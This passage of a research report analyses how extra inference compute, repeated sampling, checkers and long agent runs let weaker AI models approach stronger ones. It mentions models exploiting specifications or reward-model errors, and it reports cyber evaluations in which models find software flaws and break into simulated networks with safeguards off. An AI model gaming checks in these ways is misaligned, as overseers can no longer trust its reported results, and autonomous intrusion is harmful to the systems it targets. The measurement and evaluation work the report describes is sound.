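A formal proof covers every possible input, so it can rule out errors that tests miss. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had models write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a formal specification. An automatic solver handles the routine parts of each proof, and the model proves the rest in Lean. When Lean rejects a proof, the model gets the error message and tries again.

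On Verina, a benchmark of such tasks, Claude 4.5 Opus solved 74.1% with 16 independent attempts per task and up to 32 rounds of correction in each attempt. With the same allowance, GPT-5 solved 64.6%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 63.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 55.6%. The best and worst of these models were therefore 18.5 points apart even with a perfect checker and up to 512 rounds per task. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B solved 30.2%, but it had only four attempts of 16 rounds each, an eighth of the allowance, so this result doesn't show how many tasks it could solve with the full allowance.

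Gloeckle and colleagues found that scores kept rising as compute increased by several orders of magnitude. The best split between rounds and attempts depended on the size of the compute budget. The simple coverage formula applies to the 16 attempts but not to the rounds within them, since each round can build on the last.

A proof checker is also only as good as the specification. Some Verina specifications contain a formula that computes the right output, so a model can copy it into its program and make the proof trivial. The researchers therefore required programs to compute the output step by step. They used a language model to enforce this rule, which brought back some of the uncertainty that Lean had removed.

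The gains from sampling shrink quickly when a checker can only score answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With a perfect checker, a correct answer always wins, and the chance of failure falls roughly as e^(−np), where n is the number of attempts and p is the chance that each one is correct. With an imperfect scorer, it can fall only as a power of n. If the scores of wrong answers are more widely spread than those of correct ones, extra attempts eventually make the result worse. For bell-shaped scores, the top wrong score catches up with the top correct score at about n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²], where μ is the average score, σ is the spread, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If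 correct answers score one point higher on average and the spread of wrong answers is 0.3 points larger, this happens at about 260 attempts.

### Whether training widens what a model can solve

Recent reasoning models owe much of their advantage to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer lets a model attempt problems that a checker can grade, then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. A follower without this training can find the same solutions by sampling more if the training only makes success more frequent, but sampling won't be enough if the training lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

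Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes. On a set of grade-school problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest questions it had answered correctly.

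Later papers disagree about whether untrained models overtake trained ones. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tested nine public models, including four that earlier work had used as its main evidence. Only one narrowly met the paper's statistical standard for a crossover, and none did after a correction for multiple comparisons. The paper also found that tight limits on answer length can create or hide a crossover, because untrained models produce rambling answers that are cut off more often.

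*Flat-RLVR* (2026) found gains and losses of similar size. With standard training, a model lost 6.3% of the problems it could originally solve and gained 5.4% that it could not. With a modified method, it lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on grade-school mathematics. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its coverage at 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model already had the knowledge, but its coverage started so high that the test had little room to show anything new.

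Part of the disagreement may come from what the model had already been trained on. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning at different stages. This only made success more frequent when the model had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, but otherwise it also raised coverage at 32 attempts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied small models in an artificial setting and found that the outcome depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to contain a success with the new behaviour. If every attempt in a group fails, the training has no success to reinforce.

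For a follower, the difference between gaining a new ability and succeeding more often is partly one of degree. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a task from one in a million to one in ten. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts rises from 0.03% to nearly 100%, and an experimenter would record a new ability. The untrained model could still match the trained one, but it would need about 105,000 times as many attempts. If training instead raises the rate from 2% to 60%, the untrained model would need only about 45 times as many.

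In most of these experiments, such training changed coverage at a few hundred attempts by only a few points, so a follower can recover most of its benefit by sampling. But the experiments used small open-weight models and fairly short training runs. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, or training in which a model acts over many steps, could add more. Sampling also can't supply what a follower's model never learned in pre-training, as Pythia's failure on CodeContests shows. Yue and colleagues found that training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning did raise coverage at every number of attempts.

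### The software flaws found by Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave only selected organisations access, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, a post for the security firm AISLE, Fort replied that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. Fort showed eight models, most of them open-weight, the function containing a flaw that Mythos had found in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight spotted the flaw, including OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B. Only one recovered the full chain of reasoning for a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

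AISLE sells a system for finding such flaws. The test left out most of the search, because Fort had already selected the right function and explained where its input came from. According to the review *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, written by a former penetration tester, the OpenBSD prompt also told the models which comparison to examine. Anthropic had given Mythos a whole program and asked it, in effect, to find a vulnerability. Fort acknowledges that the experiments don't show small models finding and exploiting these flaws on their own, and later called the tests "toy experiments" in a comment on the review.

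Models did much worse in independent tests that gave them more code. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) ran five models eight times on each of the two files containing the flaws. No model gave a fully correct account of either flaw, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of its mechanism every time, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six of eight runs.

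David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the right files for six flaws linked to Mythos and let each model try three times per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the target flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude Opus model in 1, and the open-weight Kimi K2 in none. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Opus 4, from May 2025, so the test may understate what newer Claude models could do.

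These tests rule out frequent success but are weak evidence of what hundreds of attempts would achieve. A model that finds a flaw 2% of the time would fail three times in a row 94% of the time, and eight straight failures are compatible with a success rate of 31%. Kimi K2's 18 attempts cost $3.50 in total and GPT-5.5's cost $60.87, so one GPT-5.5 attempt cost about as much as 17 by Kimi K2. The review of the AISLE claim cites an experiment by the security researcher LiveOverflow in which small models found the same flaws as large ones after several runs, but the experiment did not measure false alarms.

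False alarms are the main obstacle to searching a large program with a weak model. After publication, Fort showed six of the models the corrected FreeBSD function, three times each. Only GPT-OSS-120B recognised it as safe every time, and three models reported a flaw every time. If a model wrongly flags even 10% of 10,000 safe functions, someone has to sort through 1,000 false reports to find the real flaw.

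A reliable checker would remove most of that work. One exists for many memory errors, because an input that crashes the program under a memory-error detector confirms that something is wrong. Anthropic used this kind of check with Mythos, and a follower can use it too. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes an agent that infers what a program's code is supposed to guarantee and looks for violations. Running on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agent took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had reported first. That is a single case, and the researchers chose a flaw they already knew existed.

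## Choosing among attempts without a reliable checker

Without a reliable checker, a follower can have a correct answer among thousands of attempts and still submit a wrong one. Brown and colleagues measured this on MATH word problems, which have no equivalent of a proof checker or test suite. When they increased the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 79.8% to 95.3%. The share for which common selection methods picked the correct answer rose only from 38.7% to 39.8%. At 10,000 attempts, selection missed an available correct answer on more than half of the problems.

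The researchers tried majority voting, best-of-n with a scoring model, and a vote weighted by each attempt's score. All three stopped improving at around 100 attempts. On GSM8K, an easier set of grade-school problems, the researchers read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found it sound in more than 90% of cases. At least on that set, lucky guesses don't explain the gap between how often the model produced a correct answer and how often these methods selected one, and a better checker would have had sound reasoning to recognise.

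### Majority voting

Majority voting needs no checker. It picks the most common answer, even if that answer has less than half of the votes. As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the model's probability of giving that answer, so the vote converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 35%, perhaps because of a tempting mistake. The remaining 35% of attempts give various other answers that rarely repeat. A vote over 10 attempts is right more often than a single attempt, about 42% of the time, because the answers that rarely repeat can no longer win. But a vote over 100 attempts is right only 27% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 only 2.5%. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is already 97% after 10 attempts.

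A slightly better model might give the correct answer in 36% of attempts and the tempting wrong one in 30%. With enough votes, it would almost always get this question right, while the weaker model would almost always get it wrong. Voting can therefore widen a small difference in accuracy between the stronger and weaker models.

As attempts are added, the accuracy of voting on a benchmark levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Brown and colleagues found problems in both MATH and GSM8K that Llama-3 models solved in 1% of attempts or fewer. Correct answers this rare raise coverage but usually lose the vote. Voting also requires answers that match exactly, so it works for numbers and multiple-choice questions but not for essays or large programs, where two attempts are almost never identical.

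### Picking the highest score

Best-of-n can find a rare correct answer that would lose a vote, if the checker rates it highest. On open-ended tasks, the checker is often a reward model, a neural network trained on examples of better and worse answers to score each answer. The scores match quality only roughly, and some confident wrong answers score very well.

Picking the highest-scoring attempt favours good answers, but also answers that the scoring model overrates. Extra attempts can therefore make the result worse, as in the model by Yano and colleagues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton analysed this effect, known as over-optimisation, in 2022. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is a wrong answer that gets the highest possible score, which no correct answer ever gets. Someone who makes 10 attempts has a 0.1% chance of submitting such an answer, while someone who makes 10,000 has a 63% chance. A follower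 who relies on a huge number of attempts is therefore more exposed to flaws in the scoring model than a leader who makes only a few.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a general form of this result. As the number of attempts grows, the success rate of best-of-n approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores. That share varies a lot between tasks. A score that combined many weak checkers picked a correct answer for 86% to 93% of the problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On the science questions of GPQA, the same score picked a correct answer for only about 43%, less than a single call to one judge (46% to 49%). *FUSE* (2026) also notes that the quality of imperfect checkers limits how well combining them works. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) cites a proof by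 Huang and colleagues that average quality under best-of-n may not keep rising with the number of attempts.

Combining scores with a vote reduces the problem. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scoring model and used it to choose among 32 attempts by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
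|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-n by score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Vote and scores combined | 85.5% | 69.1% | 65.6% |

On both mathematics exams, choosing the attempt with the highest score did worse than choosing the most common answer. The combined method groups the attempts by final answer and picks the group with the highest average score after a penalty for small groups, so an overrated answer that appears only once rarely wins.

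### The ceiling set by false positives

Some checkers only accept or reject, as a test suite does with a program. An operator who keeps trying until an attempt passes may end up with a false positive. Let a be the chance that an attempt is correct and the checker accepts it, and w the chance that it is wrong and the checker accepts it. Iyengar's formula for the chance of submitting a correct answer after n attempts is then

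success = a/(a + w) × [1 − (1 − a − w)^n].

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The fraction a/(a + w) is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Extra attempts don't raise this share, so the success rate can't exceed it.

Suppose that 10% of a follower's attempts are correct and pass, while 5% are wrong and also pass. The ceiling is 10/15, or 67%.

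| Attempts | Success with a perfect checker | Success with this checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% |
| 10 | 65% | 54% |
| 30 | 96% | 66% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% |

The flawed checker lowers accuracy only a little with five attempts, but by about 30 percentage points with 30. If a rival's model is right 75% of the time on one try, the follower can't match it with any amount of compute. To reach 75%, the follower would need a checker that let wrong answers through in at most 3.3% of attempts. A weaker model needs a stricter checker, so the limit would fall to 0.33% if the follower's model were correct in only 1% of attempts.

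*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) studies checkers of different strengths, including artificial ones that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. For a model that is correct in 10% of attempts, the formula gives a ceiling of only 31% with a checker that rejects 75% of wrong answers. Raising the ceiling to 75% requires a checker that rejects 96% of them.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024; published at ICLR 2026) measured the ceiling for real models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Their checker was the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Those tests miss many errors, so they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add far more tests to the same tasks, to find out which of the accepted programs were correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. In one false positive, a program meant to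 return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families. For some weak models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so even unlimited compute could not have brought them level with one GPT-4o attempt. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, more than 10% of accepted programs were wrong.

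A strong model's mistakes are subtler than a weak model's, so they pass tests more easily, but it makes far fewer of them. Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval+ data for 17 models and found that the original tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a weak model. If the strong model were correct 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, then at these rates about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

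The experiment by Stroebl and colleagues covers only short programs written by models from 2024 or earlier and checked with human-written tests. It also assumes that the tests never reject a correct program. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected some solutions that the benchmark lists as correct. Such a rejection does little harm when a follower can try again, but it matters when there is only one attempt. Iyengar found that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, filtering a single attempt through a language-model checker lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

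### When a wrong answer is worse than none

Under this ceiling, a wrong answer counts as no worse than no answer. In practice, a program with a hidden bug can do more harm than a working one does good. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each model one point for submitting a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty of up to eight points for submitting a wrong one. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested, even if compute was free. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to attempt the task.

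The best number of attempts is low because the tasks that remain after a few rejections are mostly hard ones. In the researchers' figures for Llama 3.1 8B, about 58% of the HumanEval tasks are easy for the model, which solves them 87% of the time. It solves the other 42% only 13% of the time. The original tests reject 75% of wrong programs. If they have rejected every earlier attempt, the chances for the next one are as follows:

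| Attempt | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| Second | 26% | 19% | 56% |
| Third | 15% | 21% | 64% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt isn't worth making. If the harm is twice as large, the second isn't either, and if it is ten times as large, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average. But for the Code Llama and Command families, the share of false positives rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, so the best number of attempts was much higher when the harm from a wrong program was small. The researchers could not explain why these models differed.

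### Spending compute on checking

The ceiling applies to a fixed checker, but a follower can spend compute on better checks. HumanEval+, for example, adds tests that catch errors the original tests miss. Where nobody can write a test, a language model can read an attempt and look for mistakes.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 29 models find wrong steps in solutions to very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar competitions. Mathematicians marked 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, which took more than 500 hours. The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps that a model accepts and the share of wrong steps that it catches, so a model that accepts everything scores zero.

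Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the score of gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6 and that of gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9. However, a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20B was no better than one quick check. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker has to work through a proof in order, so thinking more about each step helps more than another quick check.

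Weak checkers failed because they accepted almost everything. The published scores imply that Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only 10% of the wrong ones, while GPT-5 caught about 79%. Models that were better at solving hard problems were generally better at checking too, so a follower's model is likely to be worse at both.

Other results from the same benchmark are more encouraging for a follower. Mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers, were the easiest to catch for both strong and weak checkers. On most problems, each solver judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. That is a low bar, however, because a checker that accepted every step would judge the same share correctly as the solver had written correctly.

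Repeated checks help only if their errors are at least partly independent. Iyengar gives an example in which a judge has a 75% chance of accepting each of 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting each of the rest. A single judgement accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. A majority vote over many judgements accepts 60%, because it always accepts the answers that the judge usually accepts. Real judges also shared errors on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of one changed final success by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, the same change reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final success by 4.8 points when there were 64 attempts to choose from.

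Language-model judges often give two attempts the same grade. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, avoided such ties by averaging 20 possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. Their checker preferred the correct attempt in 74.7% of pairs with one evaluation and 77.5% with 16. Most of the gain came from the first few added evaluations, since averaging removes random errors but not biases that the evaluations share.

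Kwok and colleagues then used the checker to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each command-line task in Terminal-Bench V2. Success rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect choice would have given 92.1%. The checker was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older and weaker model, so a checker need not be as good as the model it checks. On SWE-bench Verified, the checker chose among three attempts, each by a different model. Success was 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three models alone and 84.4% for a perfect choice. In both cases, the checker achieved well under half of the gain that a perfect choice would have.

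These gains can take a lot of compute. Each comparison of two attempts used three criteria and eight evaluations per criterion. Montgomery and colleagues found that having a language model write out one check for each of 32 solutions took over 50% more compute than generating the solutions. Their small scoring model added only 2%. Below about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per question, roughly enough to generate 35 solutions, combining a vote with the small model's scores gave better results than written checks for the same compute. Above that, written checks eventually did better. Montgomery and colleagues also cite an analysis by Singhi and colleagues, in which written checks took up to eight times as much compute as majority voting to reach the same accuracy and gave only small gains at 128 times.

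A follower with many chips can run such checks once further attempts stop helping. The leader can run them too, on better attempts and probably with a better checker.

### Work that lacks a good checker

Stroebl and colleagues note that most fields have no perfect checker. Brown and colleagues give the example of creative writing, where comparing attempts is subjective. They suggest translating some tasks into a form that a machine can check, such as rewriting an informal mathematical argument in Lean, but this works only where someone can state exactly what counts as correct.

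Strategy usually lacks such a statement. The results of a military or business plan may take months to appear, and they depend on how opponents respond. The owner can normally carry out only one plan, so nobody finds out whether the rejected ones would have worked better. A simulation can rank thousands of plans in advance, but it is an imperfect scoring model, and the top-ranked plan may exploit an error in it.

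Persuasion is easier to measure, because a campaign can show different messages to different people and compare their responses. But each test takes people and time, which more chips can't supply. Using a model to predict people's responses is faster, but choosing the best of many thousands of messages by its predictions risks over-optimisation.

Human experts can also check attempts, but slowly. If a planning staff can assess 20 proposals a day, a follower that generates 10,000 needs an automatic checker to choose which 20 the staff reads. The staff will never see a good proposal that this checker ranks too low.

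## Longer runs by a single agent

A follower can keep one agent working for longer instead of starting many attempts. Each step can then use what earlier steps found, such as an error message or the result of a calculation. However, the answer takes longer to arrive, and an early mistake can spoil all the work that depends on it.

### How one run absorbs more compute

A model can write more reasoning before it answers, but only up to the size of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. An agent can also run commands or calculations and read the results. When the window fills up, the controlling program can have the model summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary, a technique called compaction. This removes the limit on length, though later steps can't recover details that the summary leaves out. If a checker is available, the agent can also submit an answer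 and keep working if the answer is wrong.

Token counts grow faster than the number of steps because the model rereads its context at every step. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their runs that 50 steps on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software-engineering tasks, take about 473,000 tokens and 250 steps take about 16 million. By that estimate, five times as many steps take about 34 times as many tokens. Compute grows more slowly than the token count because an operator can store and reuse much of the work of reading earlier text.

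### Budgets of up to 100 million tokens

In their June 2026 study for the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen and colleagues gave models between five million and 100 million tokens per run. They used the same simple agent program to test six models on five benchmarks: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also added the institute's existing data from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the number of models to 12. One was a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and allowed up to 100 million.

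On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten runs per task. In five runs, the program reported after each submission whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other five, the program reported only that it had saved the answer. It allowed up to 999 submissions per run, but ended a run if another model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

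A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no feedback. The scores are therefore closer to coverage than to single-attempt accuracy.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
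| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget. TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, gained almost as much per tenfold increase in tokens as FrontierMath, though the estimate comes from a narrow range of budgets. TerminalBench's total gain was small because its usual budget was already large. SWE-Bench Pro also has a large usual budget, but its scores had nearly stopped rising.

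The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The newer models' training data may also have included some of the FrontierMath problems.

Telling models whether their answers were correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where it raised the average gain from 8.3 points to 15.5. Models there improved by submitting one short answer after another, and took 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the benefit of resubmitting, compared with three on FrontierMath and HealthBench. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying every option. A follower rarely has an answer key for expert questions, so 8.3 points is the more realistic gain for such work.

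Most runs without feedback did not use up their budgets. On four of the five benchmarks, between 92% and 100% of these runs ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, so a larger budget would have changed nothing. On the fifth, TerminalBench, about a third ran out of tokens.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues divided the progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. Reliability is how often the model solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it takes to solve them. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest release date to the newest, for a task of average difficulty.

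| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | no clear change |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +48.8 | +21.8 | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | 19% fewer |

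A follower can make up for lower efficiency by running its model for longer. On capture-the-flag tasks within its reach, the oldest model would need about four times as many output tokens as the newest, and on HealthBench about twice as many. Repeated runs can make up for lower reliability if a checker can identify the successful ones. Limited reach is the hardest to make up for. Reach grew on all six benchmarks, and on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks it grew most among the harder problems.

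A model can sometimes solve tasks outside its measured reach. If it solves a task in 10% of runs, it has only a 26% chance of solving it at least twice in ten runs, so the study would usually count the task as out of reach. With 22 runs, the same model has a 90% chance of solving it at least once. Part of the newer models' gain in reach may therefore come from tasks that older models solve rarely, and a follower with a checker can offset that part with more runs. The measure doesn't separate these tasks from ones the older models could never solve.

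McFadyen and colleagues do not calculate how many times as many tokens an older model needs to match a newer one's score, but their other measurements suggest that this multiple depends heavily on the benchmark. The rank correlation between a model's release date and its rise in score per tenfold increase in tokens was 0.94 on capture-the-flag tasks and 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. A correlation of 1 would mean that every newer model gained more than every older one. On tasks like these, an older model needs a growing multiple as the newer model uses more tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam the correlation was only 0.07, so the multiple could stay roughly constant until the older model's score levels off. On HealthBench, newer models scored hardly any higher than older ones even at the largest token budget.

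Older models levelled off sooner on some benchmarks, most clearly FrontierMath, but not on all of them. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models tested, stopped improving early, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off only after completing most of the attack. On TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, every model was still improving at the largest budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still improving both with and without feedback, while the newer GPT-5.4 had stopped improving in at least one of those conditions.

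### One long run or ten shorter ones

The same number of tokens can be used for one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run using the full token budget with ten runs that shared it, counting the ten as a success if any of them solved the task.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total budget at which ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
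| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

On HealthBench, which has no simple right answers, a run counted as successful if its best score was above the median. Splitting the token budget across several runs helps only if each run has enough tokens to make progress. Self-contained questions need very few tokens, while tasks where the agent has to explore a software project or build up a calculation need millions.

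On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into several shorter runs. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did better with one long run. With a large budget, a follower that has an older model and a good checker may therefore do better by restarting the model often, while the leader may do better by keeping a newer model running.

### A network that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into

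What an agent can do can change abruptly from one model to the next, as a harder cybersecurity test shows. Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network so far, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

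Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, the second-best model, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its median time was 42.6 hours and its median cost was $429, about 2.8 and 2.6 times as high. GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed despite the compute it used.

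The institute ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Success under these conditions may take less skill than the network's design suggests.

GPT-5.6 Sol might still have succeeded with a larger budget or many more runs, since even twelve failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate as high as 22%. On other tests the gap between the models was smaller. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares them on FrontierCyber, a set of security challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra, 15% of the medium ones compared with 30%, and 17% of the hard ones compared with 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top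 category.

If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 17% chance of solving each hard challenge and GPT-6 Astra had a 39% chance, three attempts by Sol would be slightly more likely to succeed than one by Astra. But if Sol always solves a few of the challenges and never solves the rest, more attempts would add nothing. An average success rate doesn't show which of these is true.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

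Extra reasoning can also make a model less accurate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so the researchers built five main tasks to look for conditions that cause one. Agarwal and colleagues describe two kinds of these tasks, counting problems with distracting details and predictions from data with misleading correlations. Longer reasoning on such tasks can reinforce an early mistake. Because the researchers were looking for this effect, their results show that it occurs but not how common it is.

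Gema and colleagues also tested tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, and found that longer reasoning did little harm on those tasks. More training and more reasoning therefore seem to cause different kinds of failure. A follower who uses longer reasoning in place of a larger model may avoid some of the larger model's errors but make others.

In December 2025, Agarwal and colleagues studied answers to ordinary test questions from AIME and GPQA Diamond. For each model, they compared the accuracy of answers shorter than the model's median length with the accuracy of longer answers. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

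| Model | Easy, short answers | Easy, long answers | Hard, short answers | Hard, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 90% | 52% | 51% | 20% |

On easy problems, short answers were more accurate for all eight models. On hard problems, long answers were clearly better for Qwen3-32B and somewhat better for GPT-OSS-120B. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the training method explains the difference, because a common form of reinforcement learning is known to bias answer length.

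These figures compare answers whose length the model determined. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so cutting the reasoning short would not necessarily help. The researchers used only problems with both short and long answers, which reduces the effect of problem difficulty but may not remove it. A follower can still use the pattern by starting many attempts with a model such as DeepSeek-R1 and taking a vote among the first few to finish, which saves tokens and time.

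Agarwal and colleagues also tested beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once and extends the most probable ones. Keeping more partial answers used more compute without improving accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply once the search kept more than two.

An agent can also find a correct answer and then abandon it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission of each run without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models replaced good answers with worse ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers and the rates did not change. In a small trial, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

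### Runs that stall

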